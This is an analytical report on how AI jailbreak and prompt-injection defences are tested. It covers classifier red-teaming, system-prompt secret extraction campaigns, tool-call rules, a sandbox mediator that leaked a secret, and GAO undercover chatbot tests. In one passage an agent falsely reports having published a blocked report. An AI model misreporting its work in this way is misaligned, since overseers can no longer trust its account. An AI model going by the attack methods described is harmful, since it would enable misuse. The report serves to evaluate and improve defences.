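| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange filter | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage exchange filter | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with activation probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the exchange filter, which reads the request and the answer together, "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". The observed rate did fall by that much, but the counts are so small that they are only weak evidence that the underlying rate fell.

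To see this, suppose the two versions were equally vulnerable and that queries are independent. The exchange filter received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The chance that two or fewer did is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

A gap at least this favourable to the exchange filter would therefore appear a quarter of the time even if it made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange filter could be anywhere from twenty times as good to half as good. The queries also aren't really independent, which weakens the comparison further.

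Pooling the three later versions, which all read the request and answer together, strengthens the evidence a little. They had 8 vulnerabilities in total across 993,000 queries, and the same calculation against 13 in 695,000 gives a probability of about 0.045. That is suggestive, and there is also good reason to expect an improvement, because the exchange filter was designed to close a gap that attackers had used.

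However, this isn't a clean ablation, because the protected model changed along with the filter. Cunningham and colleagues argue this matters little, because earlier work found that the filters mostly determine the system's robustness. The attackers' task also changed for the last two versions. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better-prepared attackers would make the later versions look less robust than they are, while harder questions would make them look more robust, and nobody can distinguish the two effects using only the totals.

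Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. If discoveries come at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one per 580 hours. The public trial in February 2025 produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,736 hours of red teaming would produce none 63% of the time. This result is therefore compatible with the final system being no stronger than the one that members of the public broke in a week, although its low count of high-risk vulnerabilities suggests that it is stronger.

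The two-stage version shows the risk of relying on a single group of attackers. No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote, but the table's vulnerability count doesn't include those jailbreaks.

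Some failures occur only in the assembled system. In the 2025 red teaming, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the answer. A test of the filter alone would have counted this as a successful defence, because the filter's decision was correct.

### Nine configurations for protecting a secret

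Developers sometimes put passwords or access codes in a system prompt, and an attacker may be able to talk the model into revealing them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested nine configurations of an assistant with three such secrets: one with no defence, six with a single defence, one with all six, and one with all except the output filter.

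Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its own safety filters off, served as both assistant and attacker. In each round the attacker sent ten messages, kept the five that had scored best, and wrote new ones based on them and on the assistant's replies. A program scored every reply, giving 0.30 for each secret that appeared, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each run of at least seven words from the system prompt. A campaign ended when a reply scored 0.9, which takes all three secrets, or after 500 rounds.

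Five of the six single defences broke within 300 rounds:

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's message, by fixed patterns and by a model | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marks around the user's text that label it as data | 84 |
| Instructions ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and end of the prompt | 277 |

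Each figure comes from a single campaign, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the defences. It is more useful as evidence that short tests can mislead. The defence with security rules at both ends had no leak scored above 0.05 in the first 25 rounds, but it leaked everything in round 277. Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped, so a tester who stopped early would have had little warning.

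The sixth defence was an output filter in ordinary program code, which blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Neither the filter alone nor the full set of six defences leaked anything. Deep and colleagues ran each of them three times for 500 rounds and report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 make 30,000, so the 15,000 is presumably the number for each configuration.)

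How much does this zero prove? If all 15,000 attacks were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.02%. But the attacks in a campaign descend from one another. Counting the six campaigns as six observations gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

so as many as 39% of such campaigns might succeed. Even that pools two different configurations. For either one alone, three campaigns give a bound of 63%.

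The main weakness is in the scoring, and a bigger sample wouldn't have fixed it. The filter blocked replies containing text from the prompt, and the scorer searched the replies for the same text. If the assistant had written a secret in an altered form, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have given it zero. The filter was built to block any reply that could score points, so if the code worked, the result was nearly certain before the first attack. The attacker couldn't find the gap by trial and error either, because it used the same score to decide which attacks to keep.

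Deep and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of future work that both the filter and the scorer miss paraphrased and encoded secrets, but their abstract still calls output filtering the only defence that held. The study supports the narrower claim that a hard-coded filter stops exact copies of a known secret, however thoroughly an attacker has misled the model, and that the other defences failed to do so on their own. Testing for altered copies requires a scorer that checks for something the filter doesn't. For example, a person could read a sample of the replies that passed, or a program could try to decode them.

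Without the output filter, 23 replies in 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the paper counts this among the failures of defences that depend on the model. But the worst score was 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so no reply contained an exact copy of a secret. Each of the five defences had failed completely on its own, but together they protected the secrets for 500 rounds. This is weak evidence for combining imperfect layers, because it comes from one campaign.

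Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells tests of AI systems. The paper advises keeping AI systems that handle sensitive work away from the public until tools like Swept AI's have verified their defences. The company benefits from the conclusion that most defences fail and need testing, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

### Rules on tool calls

The usual way to test hard-coded rules on an agent's tool calls is to try prompt injections and record how often the attacker succeeds. *Sapien* (2026) objects that this mixes up the strength of the rules with the model's own resistance to planted instructions. If the model ignores an instruction, it doesn't make the tool call the attacker wanted, so the rules aren't tested.

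*NOMOS* separates the agent's behavior from the wrapper's effect by counting attempted attacker calls as well as successful attacks. Its compiler uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, discards the defective ones, and enforces the rest in code. One banking rule, for instance, allows payments only to people whom the user named or who already appear in the account's history. Without the rules, the agent issued the attacker's call in 142 of 288 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and the attack succeeded in 134 (46.5%). With the rules, the agent issued the call in 122 runs, but the rules blocked it every time and no attack succeeded. The agent was about as easy to mislead as before, so the drop in successful attacks must have come from the rules.

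The study also reports how many tasks the agent finished when nobody was attacking. Every row below is for the same agent model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4.

| AgentDojo tasks | Attack success, no rules | Attack success, rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
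| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

On Slack, the rules stopped every attack and nearly all the work. A typical task there asks the agent to read a colleague's message and act on what it finds, such as a link or the name of a channel. An attack through a planted message has exactly the same form. A rule that accepts only targets the user has named can't tell the two apart, and no adjustment to that rule would change this. In banking, users mostly name the person they want to pay, so the rule costs much less. (With only 16 banking tasks, the 8-point loss there could be chance. The 76-point loss on Slack could not.)

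The zero for banking is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 8 of the 288 runs, the planted instructions led the agent to send money to somebody already in the account's history. The rules allow that, and the benchmark doesn't count it as a success because the money didn't reach the attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250. The 288 runs also cover only nine attacker goals, seven of which depend on who the recipient is, so they amount to far fewer than 288 separate tests. The adaptive attack in *NOMOS* wasn't a hard test, because even without the rules it succeeded less often than the standard attack (34.7% against 46.5%).

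The scoring can also err in the other direction. On the Slack tasks with Llama, the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 10.5% with the rules in place. In all eleven runs it counted as successes, the rules had blocked all of the attacker's calls. The benchmark scores that attacker goal by the calls the agent issues, even if they are then blocked. A tester who saw only the reported rate would have concluded that the rules had let attacks through.

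Rules can also fail silently. An earlier set of rules for Slack, compiled without one of the final checks, let through 14.3% of attacks. Some of its rules looked for an argument called "recipient" in tools that don't have one, so they never blocked anything. Because the policy appeared to cover those tools, only running the whole system or checking each rule against its tool would reveal the gap.

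*NOMOS* was written by employees of a company that has not released the compiler or the enforcement code. The same employees wrote the policies for AgentDojo. They did publish the rules, so readers can at least judge whether each rule matches its policy.

Another system, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), shows how a layer's measured value depends on the model underneath. For each task, a language model writes a short list of permitted tool calls, which code then enforces. With GPT-4o as the agent, this cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists planted instructions much better without the rules, attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. The rules removed more than 90% of successful attacks in both cases, but the attack success rate fell by 39 percentage points with GPT-4o and only 6 with Claude Sonnet 4.

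Published rates from different papers are a poor basis for choosing between such systems. When the *NOMOS* team ran Progent on the banking tasks with their own agent model, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. The team was testing a competitor and could only run the version in which a model writes the policy. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two requests to pay a bill without saying whose account to pay, so a policy written from the request alone had no recipient to check against.

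A stricter test of the rules alone assumes that the attacker already controls the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work and measures what its enforcement layer lets through. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded, and in 14 of those the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. *Sapien* goes further. It assumes that every check by a language model returns the answer the attacker wants, then searches for any permitted sequence of calls that would reach the attacker's goal. These tests overstate the risk from the complete system because they leave out the model's own resistance to attacks, but their results should hold up better when a developer replaces the model.

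How well the rules work can also depend on who writes them. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), ideal policies stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks. When a language model chose the policy, adaptive attackers succeeded in around 10% of the banking scenarios, more than fixed attacks did, but in none of the scenarios in the other three sets of tasks. An attacker can't change a policy set before the attack began, but can steer the agent towards any harmful actions the policy permits.

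### When an extra layer lets attacks back in

It is natural to assume that adding a layer can't make a system less safe. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, found a case in which it did. Their coding agent has to do small jobs, some of which end with sending a report to an approved server. Planted instructions try to make it change protected files or send out a secret. The researchers tested a guard, which checks each tool call before it runs, and a sandbox, which cuts off the network and locks the protected files. (The guard here is a set of rules, not a guard model.)

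| Configuration | Attack runs that did harm, of 36 | Harmless runs completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Guard and sandbox, with a mediator | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a text check | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox stopped every attack, but it also stopped all twelve harmless runs that needed the network. To restore those runs, the researchers added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends any request the guard has approved. The guard checks a request's destination but not its contents, so an attacker could have the secret sent to the approved server. The mediator delivered it along a route that the sandbox would have blocked.

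Singh and Srinivasa recorded what arrived at the server, and it included the secret. From the counts alone, the difference between 0 and 4 in 36 runs could easily be chance, particularly as each attack ran twice. But when a tester can trace a failure step by step like this, a few cases are enough to prove that the gap exists, though not to show how often attackers would use it.

The text check, which was meant to close the gap, blocks any message that contains a complete line from the file of secrets. It failed twice, both times on the same task, because the agent sent the secret value without the label that precedes it in the file.

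A separate set of 72 runs had the same scoring problem that affects the study of secrets in prompts. The researchers' scorer, fixed in advance, checked for exact copies of the secret and some encoded forms. With the guard alone, it detected harm in two of six attack runs, but the researchers found harm in four when they later decoded the messages by another method. This rescoring alone reduced the guard's apparent benefit over no defence from three fewer harmful runs out of six to two fewer.

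Finally, they tried the opposite approach, a rule that allows only a few exact messages and blocks everything else. In a small test, it blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because the agent had written a line break in a slightly different form. Both times, the agent then incorrectly said it had published the report. A looser version of the rule, which accepted several ways of writing the same message, allowed both reports and still blocked both attacks. However, the researchers designed this version after seeing those failures, and no attacker has yet had a chance to adapt to it.

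## Independent tests of deployed chatbots in 2026

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,500 jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found none that worked reliably. That November, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of undercover tests from the spring. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators got information from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that could help someone plan a terrorist attack.

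Both results can be true because the two teams tested different versions of the products, used different attackers, and defined success differently. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

Two companies also publish regularly updated scores. Gray Swan counts how often attacks succeed, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index in December with *Toward a safer future* (2026).

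| Test | Attacker | What counts as a success | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, July | 1,500 fixed attacks | One attack works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain | The makers' APIs, the channels that software uses to reach a model |
| GAO, spring | Investigators who improvise, for up to 24 working hours | Information that makes an attack plan viable | Ordinary consumer accounts |
| Gray Swan, continuing | Attacks from public contests | A single break, counted per attempt | Anonymised models in the contests |
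| Artificial Analysis, December | Harmful requests, some with common attack techniques | The system answers a harmful request (it also loses points for refusing harmless ones) | The makers' own services, or local copies of open models without safety classifiers |

### The price of a reusable jailbreak

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI built their attacks from 67 techniques, most of them public. They adapted the techniques because developers patch the exact wordings that circulate widely. A program made 1,000 attacks by combining techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each attack was a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and none changed in response to the system's answers.

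The test had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain only if it worked on at least four. Attacks that passed then had to work on at least half of another 24 requests. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54.

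| System | Universal in at least one domain, of 1,000 random attacks | The same, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Each cost is the team's spending on a system divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found there. These costs apply to someone who has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks attacks blindly. An expert would do much better, usually needing one or two tries, since 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain.

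FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking each of the two weak systems, Grok and Gemini, at "under $300", which is true of the simple averages. The technical report also estimates the cost for one attacker to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak in a given domain, corrected for near-duplicates. If the attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests, the cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Without this screening, it is $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The estimates depend heavily on how the attacker works, but Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini under every assumption the team tried.

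The announcement also claims that a $58 attack got harmful information out of Grok "across every domain we tested", but the technical report doesn't support this. In the report, $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the random attacks were universal in only one domain, and none was universal in biology.

FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,000 on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 random attacks suggests that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks are universal, so an attacker would need more than 330 tries on average. Timm and colleagues describe the bound as the least an attacker will have to spend, with 95% confidence. That claim is too strong because the bound applies to the average, and some attackers will succeed sooner. Even if the rate were exactly 0.3%,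 one attacker in twenty would succeed within the first 17 tries.

The bound is $14,200 for every system and domain without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker screens candidates. By the report's formula, an attacker who skips screening sends up to 13 times as many queries per candidate, so the bounds with and without screening should differ. The $14,200 looks like a common ceiling on the estimates and shouldn't count as a measurement of either system.

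### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published these results alongside a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, filtering inputs and outputs independently, training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing attacks in combination.

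A system that fails the standard is open to attacks that competitors already block. FAR.AI acknowledges that passing proves much less, because the test leaves out every attack that adapts to the target. Each adaptive attack needs its own search against the live system, which was impractical across so many attacks and requests. Adaptive attacks broke all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

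FAR.AI, a nonprofit, works with the industry it ranks. It tests models for AI developers before release, according to an article co-written by its head, Adam Gleave (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). It also gave the companies an unredacted copy of the leaderboard report before publication so that they could correct facts and fix weaknesses.

### Why biology held on all four systems

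Neither the random attacks nor the expert's attacks produced a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the cost estimates list none for the other three systems. The safety wrapper is one likely reason. Timm and colleagues also sent each harmful request ten times in plain form and recorded how often the service blocked it before the model wrote anything. The table shows these block rates, averaged over the two halves of the request set, next to the estimated cost for an attacker who screens candidates.

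| Type of request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82%, none found | 99%, none found | 100%, none found | 90%, none found |
| Chemical | 39%, $102 | 1%, $307 | 100%, none found | 1%, none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, $136 | 0%, $393 | 100%, none found | 11%, none found |
| Explosives | 0%, $164 | 0%, $316 | 100%, none found | 8%, none found |
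| Cyber | 0%, $206 | 0%, $581 | 100%, none found | 88%, none found |

The team found no universal jailbreak wherever the service blocked more than 80% of the plain requests. The pattern is clearest for Gemini, whose service blocked nearly every biological request but hardly any in the other four domains, where the team did find universal jailbreaks. Input blocking doesn't explain every result, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol let through almost all the plain chemical requests and the team still found no universal jailbreak in that domain. Either the model's own refusals or a check on its output must have stopped those attacks.

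The judge's errors could also explain why the tests found no universal jailbreaks in biology. The judge missed a third of real successes there, so a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biological requests would get credit for about 48, below the 54 it needs. Although that error rate should make universal biological jailbreaks nearly impossible to find by this method, the same expert attacks produced ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3. The judge was the same both times, so the drop from ten to none suggests a real improvement in Grok. For the other three systems, an attack that works on nearly every biological request could still have gone uncounted.

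The zeros for Claude and GPT outside biology are more reliable. FAR.AI's staff read 100 answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and concluded that none was a real success, so the judge probably missed few.

### Four undercover tests

GAO's investigators worked much more like an actual attacker. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes their procedure in detail. The investigators picked the four chatbots using a survey and web-traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. They posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits.

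The testers began with prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, basing each message on the previous answers and using what GAO calls common techniques for getting around safeguards. They planned to end each test once the chatbot gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it gave none. All four tests ended in under 12 hours.

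The investigators checked the answers more thoroughly than most academic studies do. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also located suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited suggested sites. They built nothing, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. They called a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out based on the information, whether or not the attack would succeed.

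GAO acknowledges that none of the information was new, but says the chatbots put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. The tests can't confirm that time saving because nobody planned an attack without a chatbot for comparison. They also don't show that a novice could do the same. The investigators pretended to know little about AI, but they had prepared by studying attacks, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

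All four wrappers reacted at some point by refusing, removing text or suspending an account. One company suspended the undercover account after the test ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversation the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safeguard or a fault. Such late enforcement can still hinder an attacker who needs help for weeks, but it doesn't remove a plan the attacker has already copied.

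ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO investigators tested each of four chatbots once. All four attempts succeeded, which is strong evidence that such attempts often work. If the true success rate, averaged over the four products, were below 47%, the chance of four successes would be under 5%. For any one product, a single success proves only that its safeguards can fail. GAO also withheld which chatbot produced which plan, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies.

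Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study from GAO, which has no product to sell. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans hearings on AI, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). In replies included in the 61-page report, the four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

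### Three bad answers in 325

According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses in the test and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO obtained a viable plan from the same conversations, even though a 0.9% failure rate would look good on most benchmarks.

Part of the explanation is the unit. GAO needed one success per campaign, and a campaign can contain hundreds of messages. If each of 325 responses independently had a 0.9% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad response would be 95%. (They aren't independent, since each message builds on earlier answers, but the example shows how little a low rate per response protects against somebody who keeps asking.)

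OpenAI and GAO also used different criteria. OpenAI checked each response against its policy, while GAO assessed whether the information as a whole would let someone carry out an attack. A person can assemble a dangerous plan from individually acceptable answers, because maps, event calendars and shopping advice all have innocent uses. Brinsa interprets OpenAI's count as measuring a control and GAO's as measuring an outcome. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's policy is too lax or GAO's idea of viable help is too broad. Answering that would require reading the conversations, which GAO has withheld from the public for good reason.

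### Passing one test and failing the other

The same distinction largely explains how Claude and ChatGPT could pass FAR.AI's test and fail GAO's. FAR.AI would not have counted an attack that worked on 53 of 72 requests in a domain, whereas GAO stopped at the first usable plan. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" is therefore compatible with many individual failures.

The attacks also differed, because FAR.AI's were fixed in advance while GAO's testers could reply to the chatbots. GAO first tried prewritten prompts, which failed on every chatbot, and then improvised conversation, which succeeded on every one. The failure of the prewritten prompts agrees with FAR.AI's results for Claude and ChatGPT but seems to conflict with them for Gemini and Grok. However, FAR.AI had deliberately reworked and combined public attacks, and developers may well have patched the published prompts that GAO started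 with.

The topic of the requests probably mattered too. FAR.AI tested areas in which developers have invested most, especially biology and cyber. Planning an attack on a power line takes little specialist science, and much of the information needed is ordinary information about places and equipment. AISI also found that the same model's safeguards were much harder to break for biological requests than for other harmful requests. FAR.AI's explosives domain overlaps with GAO's bomb scenario, but GAO hasn't revealed which chatbots got which scenarios, so it is unclear whether Claude or ChatGPT faced it.

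GAO and FAR.AI may also have tested different versions. GAO tested in the spring. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July, or in the models they replaced, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two weeks earlier. If the products were much weaker in the spring, the improvement must have come before the end of June. Products with the same version number may also differ. FAR.AI reached Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the APIs, at a medium reasoning setting for the first round of attacks and a high one for any attack that advanced. GAO used consumer accounts, which may have different settings or filters, or a different model if the account is free.

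The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because a wrapper can stop every ready-made attack in a large collection and still fail against a patient person who spends a few hours trying to get past it. The company statements in GAO's report don't show whether the current versions would fail in the same way.

### Breaks per message and per participant

Gray Swan, which sells AI security services, collects attacks through public contests with cash prizes. Since September 2024 it has held 19 contests, involving 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. It then uses private benchmarks to test each new model's resistance to attacks about chemical and biological weapons, both in single messages and in longer conversations. On biological misuse, the chance that a single attempt would break the model was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

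Its totals for a recent contest show how much the unit matters:

- 4,508 people took part and sent 5.7 million messages.
- 157,308 of those messages produced a break, or 2.8%.
- 1,179 people achieved at least one break, or 26%.

(The tracker's front page shows these totals beside *Hazard Hunt November '26*, which ran from 16 to 27 November. But the entry for that contest lists 24 models and the totals cover 26, so they may belong to another contest or include models missing from the ranking.)

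The participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, but only 26% of them ever succeeded. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of a break, a person who sent just 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and practically everyone who sent 1,260 would succeed. Under that assumption, the success rate would be 26% only if each person stopped after about 11 messages.

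The breaks must therefore be very unevenly spread. Successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who found a working method kept using it, while many others tried a few things and gave up. The 2.8% then mostly measures how often successful participants repeated their methods. Nasr and colleagues' contest had the same problem.

The 26% has a different weakness. It counts anyone who broke any of the 26 models, and some models are much easier to break than others. In the November contest, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For a developer, the useful number would be the share of serious participants who broke its own model within a given number of messages, which neither total provides.

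Counting messages also understates how often attacks succeed in long conversations. If an attacker always needs nine innocent messages to prepare a tenth that works, the break rate is 10% even though every attack succeeds. By this measure, OpenAI's three bad responses in 325 would put ChatGPT well below the contest average of 2.8%, although GAO's investigators got what they wanted.

### Scores that count harmless requests

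Neither the FAR.AI test nor the GAO test included harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on both. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all 360 of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests before the model ran, and a filter that strict may also block legitimate work. When Jordan ran OR-Bench-Hard on Opus 5, another Anthropic model, its filter blocked many harmless requests.

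The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis does include them. It combines five evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench and a new test of whether systems still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. For each type of harm, the index averages the share of harmful requests that a system refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

The choice of weight can decide the ranking. Suppose system A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while system B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, B wins by 91.7 to 89.3. If it counts three times as much, A wins by 91.75 to 91.25. A company that runs a chemistry helpdesk and one that runs a homework app would reasonably choose different weights. Scale AI's leaderboard for FORTRESS, a benchmark that Artificial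 Analysis adapted for one of the five evaluations, doesn't combine the two scores. It ranks models by how much harmful content they give and shows the over-refusal score alongside, so readers can weigh the two themselves.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' services, with whatever filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, because people who download a model don't have to install a filter and a motivated attacker wouldn't.

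This is a fair measure of what attackers can get, but it is misleading for a company that wants to run an open model behind a filter. Suppose two identical models each refuse 80% of harmful requests on their own. One sits behind its maker's filter, which catches three quarters of the rest, so it scores 95% on refusals. The other is open and has no filter, so it scores 80%. The filter accounts for the whole 15-point gap, and a company could close it by adding the same filter to the open model. Doing so would also change the score on harmless requests, probably for the worse. Because the index compares wrapped systems with bare models, a difference in their scores doesn't show which *model* refuses better.

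Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and the abuse of children, and left out areas like bias where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Industry partners helped identify those harms. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and more than twenty other organisations supported the work, including Gray Swan and several firms that build their own models. Some partners therefore have a commercial interest in what the index measures, though nothing suggests that any of them influenced a score. Gray Swan also has an interest in its own tracker. It publishes an independence policy, but in December it added results for a version of Nemotron that carries Gray Swan's Cygnet brand.

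### What the published figures can't settle

Where the tests cover the same companies, their results partly agree. In July, FAR.AI found OpenAI's system harder to break than Google's, and Gray Swan's November figures show the same order for newer models from the two companies. This agreement is some evidence for the ranking because different people carried out the attacks.

Biology was the best-defended domain in FAR.AI's test, but on Gray Swan's tracker all three of the models above broke slightly more often on biological requests than on chemical ones (2.9% against 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example). Both results may be right, if the filters stop reusable biological jailbreaks but let through occasional answers. Or FAR.AI's judge may have missed too many successful biological attacks. The two teams used different models, requests and judges, so the published totals are compatible with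 either explanation. Having human experts check the biological answers from FAR.AI's test would help to show which is correct.

One test's unit also cannot be converted into another's. FAR.AI's dollar figure covers automated queries, while most of GAO's cost was investigators' time. Converting a break rate per message into a success rate per campaign requires knowing how the breaks cluster, and Gray Swan's totals show that they cluster strongly.

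Repeating GAO's tests on current versions would answer the most pressing question, and Brinsa argues that company promises are no substitute. New investigators would have to write their own messages, because the original investigators wrote theirs in response to the old systems' answers. Several investigators would have to attack each product. Even if ten campaigns against one chatbot all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

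## From test results to a safety claim

After testing, a developer has to decide whether to release a system and what to tell people about it. "Our safeguards are robust" is a common kind of answer, but nobody can check it, because it leaves out who attacked, what they wanted and how hard they tried. A checkable claim gives:

- the exact configuration, including the model version, the filters and their thresholds, and how users reach the system
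- the harm, and what counts as a successful attack
- the attackers and their budget
- the measured bound on their success
- the cost to harmless users
- the date
- the events that would void the claim

With invented figures, the vague claim might become:

> Between 5 and 30 October 2026, 30 experienced attackers tried separately, for up to 40 hours each, to get detailed help with biological weapons from version 3.1 of our assistant. They used ordinary paid accounts, and we offered a $20,000 prize. The assistant's filters ran at the thresholds now in use. An attempt succeeded if two biologists judged that it had produced harmful answers to at least six of eight set questions. Nobody succeeded, so we are 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such attempts would succeed. The filters block 0.05% of ordinary traffic and 4% of harmless biology questions. This claim lapses on 31 January 2027, or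 earlier if we change the model, filters or thresholds, or if anyone reports an attack that meets the success criterion.

The 10% is rounded up from the formula for zero successes, which gives $1-0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%. It sounds much less impressive than "robust", but developers can use it to plan. A developer that expects 100 such campaigns a year can't rule out nine or ten successes.

Leaving out the attacker can change the number completely. According to SC Media, Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker that had 400 turns and could go back a step after each block succeeded 5.4% of the time, against 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. (Anthropic added that most of these tasks were simple, and that it had not yet seen a success on more realistic ones.)

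One successful attack refutes the claim that no universal jailbreak exists. It wouldn't refute the 10% bound in the example, because one success in 60 campaigns would still put the upper bound below 8%. The example claim lapses after a single success anyway, because the attacker might publish the method, and later attackers would then need no skill of their own.

### Five steps from a test to a claim

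The 95% in the example covers only sampling error. It takes for granted that the developer got everything else right:

| Step | Evidence that supports it | A common way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The test resembles the threat | A written threat model, and requests that outsiders have checked against the policy | The test uses single messages, but real attackers hold long conversations |
| The tester tried hard enough | Failed attacks by adaptive programs and skilled people, with their budgets | The tester only replays old attacks |
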